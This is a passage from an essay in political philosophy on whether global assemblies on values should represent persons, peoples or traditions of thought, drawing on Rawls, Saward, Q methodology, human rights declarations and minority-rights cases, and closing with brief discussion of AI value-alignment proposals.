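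A similar account works for traditions of thought, if we look at who taught, read and answered whom. It explains how Thomists can abandon one of Aquinas's conclusions and remain Thomists, and why two schools that stopped reading each other centuries ago may now be separate traditions. But organisers can't use it to decide whom to invite, because on Patten's account people who rebel against their upbringing still share the culture that formed them. An atheist who went to Catholic schools has a lot in common with Catholics, but few people would choose her to explain Catholic social teaching.

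### Who is a J?

People can usually live with uncertainty about who belongs to a group. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein observe in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* that this changes when something depends on the answer, as when Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples. Giving a tradition a seat in an assembly would also make it harder to leave its membership uncertain.

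They imagine that everyone in a society says who is a "J", which can stand for any group, and that a rule turns these opinions into one list. The simplest rule is that a J is anyone who claims to be one. They prove that this is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- *Consensus*: if everyone agrees about a person, the rule follows them.
- *Symmetry*: two people whose positions in the pattern of opinions match get the same result.
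- *Monotonicity*: someone on the list does not lose their place because another person comes to see them as a J, and the reverse holds for someone off the list.
- *Independence*: whether a person is on the list depends only on opinions about that person and on who else is on it.
- *The liberal principle*: the list can't be empty if anyone claims to be a J, and can't include everyone if anyone claims not to be.

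*On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* later showed that three of the five are enough.

Another of their results bears on how to count traditions. Suppose a Catholic, an Anglican and a Baptist each say which of the three belong to the same tradition.

| Whose opinion | Who belongs together | Traditions |
|---|---|---|
| The Catholic | All three | 1 |
| The Anglican | Catholic and Anglican | 2 |
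| The Baptist | Anglican and Baptist | 2 |
| The majority on each pair | Catholic and Anglican, and Anglican and Baptist, but not Catholic and Baptist | No consistent answer |

The majority's answer is inconsistent, because if the Anglican belongs with each of the other two, those two must belong together. Kasher and Rubinstein report a theorem that covers all such cases. Suppose a rule must put two people together whenever everyone does, and must settle each pair using only opinions about that pair. Then the only rules that always give a consistent answer are *oligarchic*, which means that two people belong together only if every member of some fixed group says so. In this example, there is one tradition if that group is the Catholic alone, two if it is the Anglican alone, and three if it is all three people.

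Despite this result, the number of traditions need not depend on who has the power to count them, because organisers can drop the requirement to settle each pair separately. That requirement isn't very attractive anyway, since whether Catholics and Baptists belong to one tradition may well depend on whether there are Anglicans in between. Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis "a purely logical exercise" and say that it need not support any particular answer in real life. It is useful because anyone who dislikes a result can look for the condition they reject.

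They also report Kasher's view that fairness seems to require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones. A tradition of thought is a bit like both, because calling oneself a Confucian may be enough to make one an adherent but not to make one competent to explain Confucian thought. Economists have studied compromises, such as the *consent rules* that *Group identification with (incomplete) preferences* attributes to Samet and Schmeidler, under which a person's own claim stands if enough others agree. Craven adds that some criteria, such as having a Jewish mother, concern facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Organisers can similarly check whether a would-be speaker has studied the tradition's texts, which is also a fact of this kind.

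### A monk, a scholar, a shopkeeper and a critic

Competent people can give different accounts of the same tradition. Jains, followers of an Indian religion, take nonviolence as one of their five vows. Appiah says most think it requires them to be vegetarian, but they disagree about whether they must also avoid milk products. He adds that what the vows demand depends partly on whether someone is a layperson, a monk or a nun.

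If an assembly asked what Jainism implies about dairy farming, four people could give different answers and all be telling the truth. A monk might describe a strict ideal, while a scholar might explain the old texts, which were written before factory farms existed. A shopkeeper might answer that her family has always drunk milk and that her grandmother was the best Jain she ever knew. Someone who left the religion might say that Jains avoid the question because many of them like butter.

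Scholars can make a tradition look more like a set of doctrines than it is, though they may seem the safest choice to speak for it. The British Council, reporting on Appiah's 2016 Reith lectures, quotes his claim that religion is "not in the first instance a matter of belief". He thinks people have only recently come to put belief above what they do and whom they do it with. But before an assembly can question a way of life, somebody has to turn it into reasons a stranger can assess, and a person who lives by it may never have had to do that.

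Clergy have the advantage that someone appointed them. But if organisers rely on official appointments, they will favour traditions with a hierarchy. For example, the Vatican can send a delegate, but nobody has the authority to send one for Confucianism.

The best account of a tradition depends on what the members need. If they want the strongest argument for a position, they should hear whoever states and defends it best, even if that is a scholar who doesn't accept it. If they want to treat agreement between traditions as evidence, they need to know what adherents concluded for themselves, and one bishop's statement is a poor guide to that. If they want to know where a tradition has failed, a critic may be the most helpful. Requiring a single authentic spokesperson makes the problem look harder than it is, at least when the speaker has no vote.

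### Sorting statements

Organisers could use Q methodology, the ranking method mentioned earlier, to find positions without asking any authority. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe the method in six steps.

1. *Collect statements.* Researchers gather several hundred from discussion groups, letters to newspapers, talk radio, speeches and blogs.
2. *Choose 35 to 60 of them.* To get a wide range, researchers can classify statements by what they say exists, who can act, what motives people have and how things are related, and by the metaphors they use. One British study of local sustainability used 36 statements, including "We all have to take responsibility for environmental problems."
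3. *Have people sort them.* Each participant arranges the statements in categories from "most agree" to "most disagree". A few dozen people are enough to map the positions, but finding good representatives might take several hundred.
4. *Look for patterns.* A statistical technique called factor analysis compares everyone's sorts and summarises them in a small number of typical ones. Researchers interpret each typical sort as a discourse.
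5. *Calculate loadings.* A person's loading on a discourse is the correlation between their own sort and the typical one.
6. *Choose representatives.* People with the highest loadings are the most characteristic of each discourse.

The correlation measures how similarly two people sort the same statements. Suppose there are only five statements, and each person gives them the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 in some order. If *D* is the sum of the squared differences between the two people's scores for each statement, the correlation is 1 − *D*/20. For example, if the first person's scores are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and the second's are 1, 2, 0, −2, −1, *D* is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical sorts to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

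Dryzek and Niemeyer illustrate the method with a study of political discourse in Russia in the late 1990s, which Dryzek did with Leslie Holmes. They multiply loadings by 100, so a loading of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Discourse | What it holds | Highest loading | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chastened democracy | Democracy is still worth pursuing, despite the current disasters | 70 | A public relations manager who called herself a liberal |
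| Reactionary antiliberalism | The end of the Soviet Union was a loss, and what replaced it is bad | 59 | A teacher who called himself a Russian nationalist |
| Authoritarian development | Both the Soviet Union and the present are bad, and a disciplined autocracy could bring prosperity | 60 | A student who called herself a nonpartisan atheist, and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics |

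The student and the construction worker show what the method can do. Organisers who balanced an assembly by age, sex and occupation would probably have expected the two to disagree, and might have invited both to get a range of views.

These loadings, however, show a weaker match than the numbers suggest, because the share of variation that two sorts have in common is the square of their correlation. A loading of 70 means 49% shared variation, and loadings of 59 and 60 mean about 35%. So even the most characteristic reactionary antiliberal in the study shared only about a third of the variation in his ranking with the discourse he would represent. This fits Dryzek and Niemeyer's view that people hold several discourses at once, but he would need to set aside much of his own outlook to speak for this one.

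### What the method can miss

Factor analysis can only find patterns in responses to the statements that researchers chose. If 40 statements about forests cover timber, jobs, hiking and carbon but not ancestors, no discourse about ancestors will appear, even if ancestors are the main concern of half the participants. Researchers also have to decide how many patterns to keep, and keeping more produces narrower discourses, so the method doesn't settle how many discourses there are. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that different methods might produce different representatives, and compare this to the way different electoral systems produce different party systems.

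A random sample also misses small peoples for the same reason a lottery does. If 500 people from around the world sorted the statements, the chance that at least one of them was Māori would be about one in 18. Researchers would have to seek out Māori participants, which means they would already have decided that Māori thought was worth including.

The biggest difficulty is that a discourse differs from a tradition. Q methodology shows how people think now, but not whether a position has a thousand-year-old literature, which objections its defenders have answered, or which answers failed. A Catholic and a Confucian might sort the forest statements almost identically, while two Catholics sort them very differently. The person with the highest loading on a discourse may never have read a book about the view she represents. If MacIntyre is right that a tradition's record of problems and repairs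 is much of what makes it worth hearing, the method could easily pick a speaker who doesn't know that record.

Besides Q methodology, in which participants sort statements, Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest interviews, surveys and historical studies. They think historical methods suit international questions, where the relevant people live far apart. One historical study they mention found seven environmental discourses in the United States, along with one that opposed environmentalism. For an assembly on ancestors and descendants, history seems the better way to find traditions. Q methodology could then help identify differences within each one. If 200 Jains sorted statements about animals and two clear patterns emerged, the organisers would have a good reason to invite two speakers, and some evidence against a monk's claim that all Jains agree.

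### Rule by social scientists

Someone with a high loading has not been chosen by anyone she represents. Theories of representation usually require *authorisation*, meaning that the represented permit someone to act for them, and *accountability*, meaning that the representative must answer to them. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that their method seems to replace politics with social science and could give power to "an unaccountable social scientific elite".

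They point out that existing assemblies already depend on social science, since experts decide which characteristics to balance in the lottery. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't remove the problem, and they also suggest remedies. Researchers should use statements from ordinary political language and leave themselves as little room for interpretation as possible. They should describe each discourse in plain words and ask the proposed representatives whether it fits them. Everyone with a high loading on a discourse could meet to choose its representative. Citizens could help select the statements and question the researchers at public hearings. The representatives shouldn't run those hearings, because they owe their seats to the procedure under review.

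Letting people with high loadings choose who speaks is the best of these proposals for authorisation, because it gives the decision to people who hold the view. It works less well for traditions, since a Thomist counterpart of the Russian construction worker may not know who could explain Thomism. Organisers could add a check on competence, for example by letting adherents choose from a list of people who know the texts.

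Accountability is harder, because these representatives never face re-election. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that a representative should keep speaking in terms that make sense within her discourse. She may change her mind, but she must justify the change in those terms. Environmentalists fail this test if they stop saying that nature matters for its own sake and talk only about its economic benefits. A Māori speaker could come to support reopening a forest, but she would have to explain why a guardian of the forest should support it, not just point out that tourists would pay.

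This standard suits traditions well because it resembles MacIntyre's account of how a tradition can learn from a rival and still reason by its own standards. But it is hard to enforce, because someone has to judge whether the explanation makes sense within the tradition, and the monk, the scholar and the shopkeeper may disagree about that too. Publicity helps, since adherents can protest if they hear something they don't recognise, but only those who follow the assembly will hear it.

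### Representation as a claim

The political theorist Michael Saward would start from the possibility of protest. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that nobody simply *is* a representative, even after an election. People make claims to represent others, and audiences accept or dispute them. He identifies five parts of such a claim, which apply to the opening case like this:

- *The maker* puts the claim forward. Here it is the organisers.
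- *The subject* is the person who is supposed to do the representing, in this case a Māori philosopher.
- *The object* is a picture of what she represents, such as Māori thought as a philosophy of guardianship.
- *The referent* is the thing itself, with all the arguments and people that the picture leaves out.
- *The audience* is whoever receives the claim, including the assembly and any Māori people who are paying attention.

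Saward's main point is that a claim to represent a group always portrays that group selectively. Politicians have to describe their constituents in some way before they can report what those constituents want. He adds that a claim succeeds only if it uses ideas its audience already recognises. This reliance on familiar ideas is a particular danger in a global assembly, where members who expect Indigenous people to talk about harmony with nature may find a speaker who does so more authentic than one who wants to discuss commercial fishing.

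Such portraits can silence people, but people can also "read back" a claim, as Saward puts it, by asking what right someone has to speak for them. A Māori accountant who had never thought of herself as part of a philosophical tradition might object to the organisers' picture of it, and the assembly would learn something from her objection.

The 2006 article explains how claims work but not which ones are legitimate. Later, in *Making Representations*, Saward suggests that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Before organisers can ask whether a tradition's members accept a speaker, they need to know who those members are, which is again the question of who is a J. A rough answer is enough if the speaker only argues, because members can hear rival speakers and compare them. Organisers would need a much more exact answer if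 she could vote on the tradition's behalf.

In the exchange *Making representations*, a critic of Saward doubts that his theory needs a referent, since people need only be able to offer rival interpretations of the same object. This may be true of what a constituency wants, which is hard to separate from what people say about it. It is less convincing for a tradition with texts. Scholars can disagree for centuries about what Confucius meant, but a speaker who told the assembly that the *Analects* contains no version of the Golden Rule would be wrong, even if every Confucian in the room had voted for her.

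## Persons and peoples in international theory and declarations

Organisers who can't settle who speaks for a tradition might represent whole peoples instead, because most peoples have a government that can send a delegate. John Rawls gives the best-known theory of this kind in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He asks how peoples with very different values should treat one another, and the parties who settle the answer are peoples rather than persons. Diplomats, lawyers and religious leaders who have tried to write down values for the whole world also had to choose between persons and groups.

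### Why Rawls represents peoples

In the choice described earlier, which Rawls calls the *original position*, people pick principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He calls this lack of knowledge the *veil of ignorance*. *The Law of Peoples* adds a second original position, in which a representative of each people chooses. She knows that her people has a liberal democracy, but not how large, strong or rich in resources it is, so she can't favour rules that suit big peoples or small ones.

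The representatives accept eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Peoples are independent and equal, and they must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence, observe limits in war and honour human rights. They must also help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. Rawls then repeats the exercise for "decent" peoples, whose societies aren't liberal but leave their neighbours in peace and protect basic human rights. He thinks their representatives would accept the same principles.

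A global original position could have represented all the world's persons instead of peoples. Rawls objects that this would amount to giving everyone the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy, which assumes that no other kind of society is acceptable without first examining the alternatives. He also worries that if liberal peoples show contempt for all others by treating them as in need of correction, they will cause bitterness and may discourage reforms that a decent people would otherwise have made for itself.

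Critics may find it odd to treat peoples as equals when some of them don't treat their own members as equals. Rawls answers by comparing peoples to churches. A government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on the same terms, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy.

Rawls says he believes some cultures are good in themselves, but his argument doesn't depend on this value collectivism. It relies on the claim that belonging to a culture and taking part in its public life is good for individuals and associations. Still, his theory often gives different answers from one that counts persons. Suppose the poorest members of one just society live on $10 a day and the poorest members of another on $20, and a transfer could raise the first group to $12 while leaving both societies just. Someone who cares ultimately about individuals has a reason to want the transfer, but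 Rawls says the Law of Peoples is indifferent.

### Being heard as a member of a group

Rawls illustrates a decent people with an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other religions practise them without fear and can rise to senior ranks in the army. Its government makes decisions through what he calls a *decent consultation hierarchy*, which follows six guidelines:

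1. The government consults every group.
2. Every person belongs to a group.
3. The body that represents a group includes some of its own members, who share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh what each body says and justify the decision if asked.
5. They decide according to the country's special priorities, such as being a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
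6. Those priorities fit into a scheme of cooperation whose terms are fair and explicit.

Rawls suggests that a people whose members are represented through groups might defend this arrangement as Hegel did, by arguing that people who vote as individuals tend to think about their own finances, whereas people who speak for a group think about wider interests. Rawls offers no evidence for this claim about behavior, and a trade association can be as preoccupied with money as any voter.

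The rules about dissent are more attractive. Members can object at some stage, often when their group chooses its representatives. Officials must reply conscientiously and can't dismiss objectors as too ignorant to understand. Objectors who are still dissatisfied can explain why and should then get a fuller answer. In Rawls's imaginary country of Kazanistan, women gained important rights this way after judges agreed that the existing norms didn't fit the country's own idea of the common good. Where a group such as women has been oppressed, he suggests that most members of the body representing it should come from those whose rights were violated, which is close to what Okin wanted.

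Nadia, who accepts her tradition's duty to ancestors but rejects its rule about daughters' land, would therefore get a hearing in Kazanistan. But she might not keep her land. The human rights that Rawls requires include personal property and treating similar cases alike, but officials could sincerely believe that sons and daughters are not similar cases. She would also have to argue from her society's idea of the common good. Jenkins (2005) points out in *Being Liberal Abroad* that people who reject that idea can only emigrate, which is why Rawls insists that a decent society must help them leave.

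### The cosmopolitan reply

Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, objects that Rawls's domestic theory counts only the interests of individuals, while his international theory doesn't count them at all. Rawls defends the difference as a way to accommodate decent peoples. But he describes both liberal and decent societies as caring about the good of their members. Pogge asks why their representatives shouldn't at least consider the individual interests that both kinds of society recognise, such as avoiding severe poverty. Rawls has no good answer to this. A representative of Kazanistan, his imagined decent society, has an obvious reason to prefer trade rules that help its farmers if she cares about them, whether or not she is a liberal.

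Other critics worry more about what happens inside a people. In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law*, Tesón (1995) responded to an earlier version of the theory. He thought it improved on theories that cover only states but was "too forgiving of serious forms of oppression in the name of liberal tolerance." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* notes, citing him, that a decent government may listen to dissidents while making a law and suppress them once it has passed.

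The encyclopedia also questions Rawls's claim that liberal peoples should tolerate decent ones much as liberal citizens tolerate neighbours of another faith. A government that follows a strict religion, unlike a neighbour who does, applies it to other people's lives. Rawls once described decent societies as accepting inequalities among themselves, and the encyclopedia objects that the people at the bottom may never have accepted them. The political theorist Andrew Kuper concluded in 2000 that Rawls's theory should become a law of persons, in which the parties would represent individuals and decide whether the world should consist of sovereign states.

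Jenkins defends Rawls by denying that he gives peoples, in the words of Beitz (2000), "an ethical status separate from that of their members." On her reading, international principles must be acceptable to individuals, including those in nonliberal societies, and representing peoples is a way to find such principles. She also stresses that Rawls is talking about political power. He thinks the world would be better if every society were liberal, but he doesn't think this entitles liberal governments to push decent societies to become liberal. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* adds that a state can use its power to limit differences among its citizens without oppressing them.

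These replies show that Rawls can tolerate decent peoples for the sake of persons, but not that only peoples should have representatives. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), Pogge agreed with Rawls that a just world could contain nonliberal societies, and that the main demand on their institutions should be to secure human rights. So someone can want individual interests to count in world affairs without wanting every country to become liberal. Rawls has a stronger argument when he says that regarding all persons as free and equal is already a liberal starting point. But decent peoples, as he defines them, already accept that nobody may be a slave, that everyone needs enough to live on, and that dissenters deserve an answer, which is enough to give individuals some weight.

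### From peoples to traditions

Rawls's peoples are groups of human beings with governments, but it is hard to say what counts as one. In *The Incoherence between Rawls’s Theories of Justice*, Pogge lists the Kurds, the Jews, the Sami and the Māori among the unclear cases. If a people needs its own government, a New Zealand delegate would presumably speak for the Māori, along with about four million others. Pogge also asks whether someone can belong to several peoples, and whether membership depends on passport, descent, culture or choice. Organisers face much the same questions about traditions.

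Rawls's *comprehensive doctrines*, which are religious, philosophical or moral views of life as a whole, are much closer to traditions of thought than peoples are, but he gives them no representatives. In the domestic original position, he hides citizens' doctrines behind the veil of ignorance so that the parties will look for principles that people with opposed but reasonable doctrines could all support, each for their own reasons. He calls this an *overlapping consensus*. In Kazanistan, Islam shapes the law and the country's priorities, but internationally Rawls represents the people of Kazanistan rather than Islam. Since Islam has adherents in nearly every country, no people's representative could speak for all of it.

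His argument from respect therefore applies only in part to traditions. An assembly that refuses to hear Māori philosophy may insult Māori people, but the philosophy itself has no self-respect to injure. The objection about oppression also applies, but less strongly, because a speaker for a tradition has no police to coerce its followers. The duty to keep answering people who remain unconvinced seems worth copying in any assembly.

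Rawls's way of handling disagreement about foundations also applies to global deliberation about values. His Law of Peoples includes human rights, but not the claim that people have equal worth in the eyes of God, or that their powers of reason entitle them to those rights. He leaves such claims out, without denying them, because some decent peoples would reject them as peculiarly Western. The United Nations had taken the same approach half a century earlier.

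### Philosophers and anthropologists in 1947

In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting a declaration of human rights, UNESCO sent scholars and public figures a questionnaire about the philosophical bases of such rights. Mohandas Gandhi replied that he had learned from his illiterate but wise mother that rights come from duties well done. The Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo wrote that classical Chinese had no word for rights. China had nonetheless long accepted that people may overthrow an oppressive ruler, and under its ethics, people were expected to fulfil their duties to their neighbours instead of claiming things for themselves. Humayun Kabir discussed rights in Islamic thought, and S. V. Puntambekar wrote about Hindu ideas of freedom.

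A committee of experts studied the replies in Paris that summer and concluded that people with very different philosophies could agree on a list of rights. Jacques Maritain, the French Catholic philosopher who introduced the published collection, recounted an observer's astonishment that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on such a list. They replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

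This was the closest the UN came to consulting traditions of thought, but the consultation was limited. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who later collected the replies, found that most came from Europe and North America. One or two scholars spoke for each major Asian tradition, and nobody asked other adherents whether they recognised the account. The replies are also weak evidence of independent agreement, since Lo, Kabir and Puntambekar had all studied at Western universities. The commission drafting the declaration paid little attention and decided not to circulate the committee's report to UN member states.

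The executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the same commission a warning in 1947. Its statement, largely the work of the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, posed the problem of how a declaration could apply to everyone and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. The argument ran roughly like this:

1. Individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures.
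2. Nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures.
3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from.
4. So a declaration based on one culture's moral code can't apply to mankind as a whole.

A value individualist could accept the first step, because it makes cultures matter for the sake of persons. But the argument has difficulty when a person disagrees with her culture. If standards are relative to a culture, Nadia's objection to the rule about daughters seems to be either a mistake about her own culture or an idea taken from another one. The failure to find a way of ranking cultures does not give anyone a reason to respect them all. The argument also undermines itself, because a duty to respect every culture would be a standard that applies to everyone.

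The board saw part of the problem, since it was writing two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany. It added that people might appeal to underlying cultural values against governments that oppress their citizens or conquer their neighbours. The anthropologist Julian Steward suspected that this was a loophole to exclude Germany from the tolerance the statement recommended. The association eventually changed its position. In 1999 it adopted a declaration that people and groups have a right to realise their capacity for culture, as long as they don't diminish the same capacity in others. The right still belongs to groups as well as persons, but both outsiders and dissenters can invoke its limit.

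### "Everyone" in 1948

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Most of its articles begin with "Everyone" or "No one". Groups appear mainly as the settings in which individuals live. Under the Declaration, people may take part in the cultural life of their community, and they have duties to it because they can develop fully only there. The drafters had considered an article on minorities, but the General Assembly left it out and asked for further study.

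Traditions still influenced the drafting through the delegates. Brazil's delegate wanted Article 1 to say that human beings are made in the image of God. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, who often drew on Confucian thought, argued for leaving out such claims because much of the world did not share them. The final article mentions neither God nor nature, so delegates could support the text for their own reasons, as Maritain had recommended. But even the shortened article may contain claims that not every tradition accepts. Rawls counts Articles 3 to 18 of the declaration as human rights proper, and describes Article 1's statement that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights as a liberal aspiration.

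Article 18 protects dissenters most directly, because it includes the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to this clause, and his country abstained in the final vote. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended the clause by quoting the Qur'an, and Pakistan voted in favour. If a single delegate had represented Islam, one of these two readings would have gone unheard. Choosing that delegate would also have been contentious, since Khan belonged to the Ahmadiyya movement, which Pakistan's parliament declared non-Muslim in 1974.

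### When religions were the signatories

The 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions, a large interfaith gathering in Chicago, came closer to making traditions the parties. The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng wrote most of its "Declaration Toward a Global Ethic", consulting more than a hundred people from different religions. By the Parliament's count, over 200 leaders from more than 40 traditions signed it, including the Dalai Lama and Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, the Archbishop of Chicago.

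The Declaration Toward a Global Ethic centres on the Golden Rule and the demand that every human being be treated humanely. From these Küng derived four commitments: to non-violence and respect for life, a just economic order, tolerance and truthfulness, and equal rights and partnership between men and women. So even the religious leaders who signed it endorsed a text about how to treat persons and didn't ask for rights for their religions.

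Küng reached agreement partly by leaving things out. The text does not mention God, because Buddhists could not have signed a statement of faith in God. It also omits abortion and euthanasia, because believers disagree about them even within a single religion. These omissions were sensible in a text that many people had to sign, but they make it less useful to an assembly that has to decide something. In the opening case, the members would learn that religious leaders accept a responsibility to future generations for the earth, air, water and soil, but not whether anyone should close a forest or what the living owe the dead. The argument from whakapapa has most to add on that last question.

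The leaders' signatures are also weaker evidence than 40 independent conclusions would be. Küng based his text on what he found the religions already shared, and the leaders could sign it but not rewrite it. Their signatures show that they found the text acceptable, but not that each tradition would have arrived at the same commitments on its own.

Most of the signers' fellow believers had not authorised them to sign, either. A Catholic woman who wanted to be a priest might have been surprised to see a cardinal endorse equal partnership between men and women. She could quote that commitment to her bishop, but the declaration gave her no way to do more. Some traditions were missing. A Greek Orthodox delegation withdrew from the Parliament because neo-pagans were taking part, and secular traditions such as liberalism had no signatories of their own.

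### Three ways to word a group's rights

A declaration of shared ethics can leave open whether a group or its members should prevail when they disagree. Drafters of legal texts have less freedom to avoid the question, and three of their solutions are worth comparing.

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects minority cultures, religions and languages through a right that "persons belonging to such minorities" hold "in community with the other members of their group". A Māori woman can therefore complain if the state stops her from practising her culture, but the article gives the culture itself no right. Article 1 gives all peoples a right of self-determination, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the covenant, does not consider individuals' claims that a state has violated that right. In 1990 it refused to rule on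 such a claim by the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in Alberta. The community still got much of the protection it wanted through its members' right under Article 27, which the committee found Canada had violated, partly because oil and gas development threatened the band's way of life.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives rights directly to peoples, including rights to existence, self-determination, natural resources, development and a satisfactory environment. The drafters never defined "peoples". In a decision published in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights recognised the Endorois community as a people with rights of their own. Kenya had evicted them from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve.

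The charter also gives traditions an unusually large place. Its preamble refers to the values of African civilisation, and it requires states to protect the morals and traditional values that the community recognises and individuals to preserve "positive African cultural values". Much depends on what counts as "positive" and who decides. A 2003 protocol on women's rights partly settles this by giving women the right to live in a positive cultural context and to help determine cultural policy at every level.

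The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) goes furthest in combining the approaches, though unlike the other two it is not a treaty. Article 1 entitles Indigenous peoples to all human rights "as a collective or as individuals". Article 34 lets them maintain their own institutions, customs, spirituality, traditions and legal systems, but "in accordance with international human rights standards". Article 46 requires anyone exercising a right in the declaration to respect everyone's human rights. It also rules out using the declaration to break up existing states. New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States voted against the declaration but later endorsed it.

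| Text | Who holds the rights | How members can answer the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 27 | Individuals, together with other members | The right is theirs, so they can use it when the state enforces their exclusion |
| African Charter | Individuals and peoples | They have their own rights, but also duties to the community and its values |
| Indigenous peoples declaration | Peoples and individuals | The group's customs must meet human rights standards |

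The Indigenous peoples declaration supports what Kymlicka calls external protections and limits what he calls internal restrictions. Nadia would do best under its Article 34, since a rule that takes land only from daughters is hard to reconcile with human rights standards on sex discrimination. Under the African Charter, she could appeal to its article against discrimination, but her elders could appeal to traditional values, and a court would have to weigh the two.

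### Who had the last word

Decisions under Article 27 have not always favored the individual, although the wording of these texts suggests that the individual always prevails. The Human Rights Committee sided with Sandra Lovelace when Canadian law kept her from returning to her reserve, but it has also put a group's interests ahead of those of a member who objected.

Ivan Kitok came from a Sami family that had herded reindeer in Sweden for more than a century. Swedish law treated anyone who had spent more than three years in another occupation as having left herding, so he lost his membership of his Sami village, and the village would not take him back. Sweden argued that the pastures could support only a limited number of herders, and that restricting the number protected the Sami way of life. In 1988 the committee accepted this, though it had serious doubts about a law that could deny an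 ethnic Sami the legal status of a Sami. It held that a restriction on one member needs a reasonable and objective justification, and must be necessary for the continued viability and welfare of the minority as a whole. Kitok could still keep reindeer, hunt and fish, although not as of right, which helped Sweden's case.

A later case concerned Māori claims to sea fisheries, which the New Zealand government and Māori negotiators agreed to settle in 1992. Māori received a share of future quota and money to buy half of a large fishing company, and gave up the right to bring further commercial claims in court. Apirana Mahuika and 18 other Māori complained to the committee that the negotiators had signed away rights that belonged to them and their tribes. The committee ruled against them in 2000. It gave weight to the government's wide consultation with Māori beforehand and to how the settlement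 took account of the cultural importance of fishing.

In both cases the committee asked whether the burden on the objector was sufficiently justified, so neither the group nor the individual won automatically. But neither the Sami village nor the Māori tribes had chosen this international committee of experts, and governments sometimes ignore its findings. The 19 complainants had been free to argue against the settlement at home and then take their case abroad, but no complainant or opposing tribe could veto it.

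## How persons and traditions could be combined in one procedure

The Human Rights Committee could weigh a group's interests against those of a member case by case, but an assembly that votes needs its rules before it meets. Those rules have to settle whether the assembly takes input from persons, traditions or both, and how it combines that input into one decision.

### Choosing persons by lot

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, and nobody has to campaign or claim to speak for others. But as in the Māori example, it often misses small groups and uncommon views. If 1% of people hold a view, a random draw of 100 people will include none of them about 37% of the time, and organisers would need about 300 seats for a 95% chance of including at least one. If five views each have 1% support, a draw of 100 will include all five only about 10% of the time.

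Adding seats helps less than these figures suggest, because members of large assemblies mostly talk in small groups. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A view held by 1% of people would have had about 60 supporters among them, but most of the discussion groups would have included none of those supporters.

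There is also no list of everyone in the world to draw participants from. The organisers of the first Global Assembly, which discussed the climate in 2021, first drew places at random, giving densely populated places a higher chance of selection. Local organisations then recruited candidates in each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who together resembled the world's population. This is sensible, but a local recruiter may not know or approach the people who disagree with everyone else in town.

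### What people would want if they knew more

A more ambitious proposal would take all living people as its input. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an extremely powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains this as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice but there is only lemonade in the fridge, you bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it had they known.

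The AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, it would stop a catastrophe that nearly everyone would want to prevent, but it would leave personal choices such as pizza toppings to individuals. In judging agreement, a strong wish among a few people could outweigh a weak one among many.

Yudkowsky argues that animals needn't be part of the input alongside people. If people would want to protect animals after thinking it through, their extrapolated wishes will include that protection. If people wouldn't, including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent. The same answer works for traditions. Māori philosophy, for example, would get as much influence as well-informed people would want it to have, which is about as much as a value individualist can grant.

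The input also leaves out the dead, which matters in the opening case. Yudkowsky chooses "people who are still alive" on the practical grounds that it is a simple boundary that everyone now involved in politics can accept, and that the dead will not complain. But someone who thinks ancestors have claims on the living could object that excluding the dead prejudges part of the question. A reader's comment on the page says that other boundaries, such as everyone who has ever lived, would be just as easy to defend.

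Nobody can carry out this procedure today, and Arbital warns against trying it with the first advanced AI. It also acknowledges that terms such as "know more" seem value-laden. If MacIntyre is right that people learn from a tradition what counts as a good argument, somebody has to choose which tradition's standards the AI uses to decide whether a person has considered an argument well. Extrapolating what the same woman would want might give different results under a Thomist's standards than under a utilitarian's.

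Language models already draw on traditions, though more crudely. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that they might offer a "view from everywhere", because they are trained on the writings of many moral traditions but have no class or nationality of their own. But traditions passed on mostly by speech will count for little, because the training data is text. Neuman also warns that one moderate answer can hide that people fall into several camps with incompatible values.

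### Asking people which values are wiser

*Moral graph elicitation* takes only persons as input too, but it asks them to judge one another's values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed it to decide what values an AI system should follow, and tried it with 500 Americans. It works like this:

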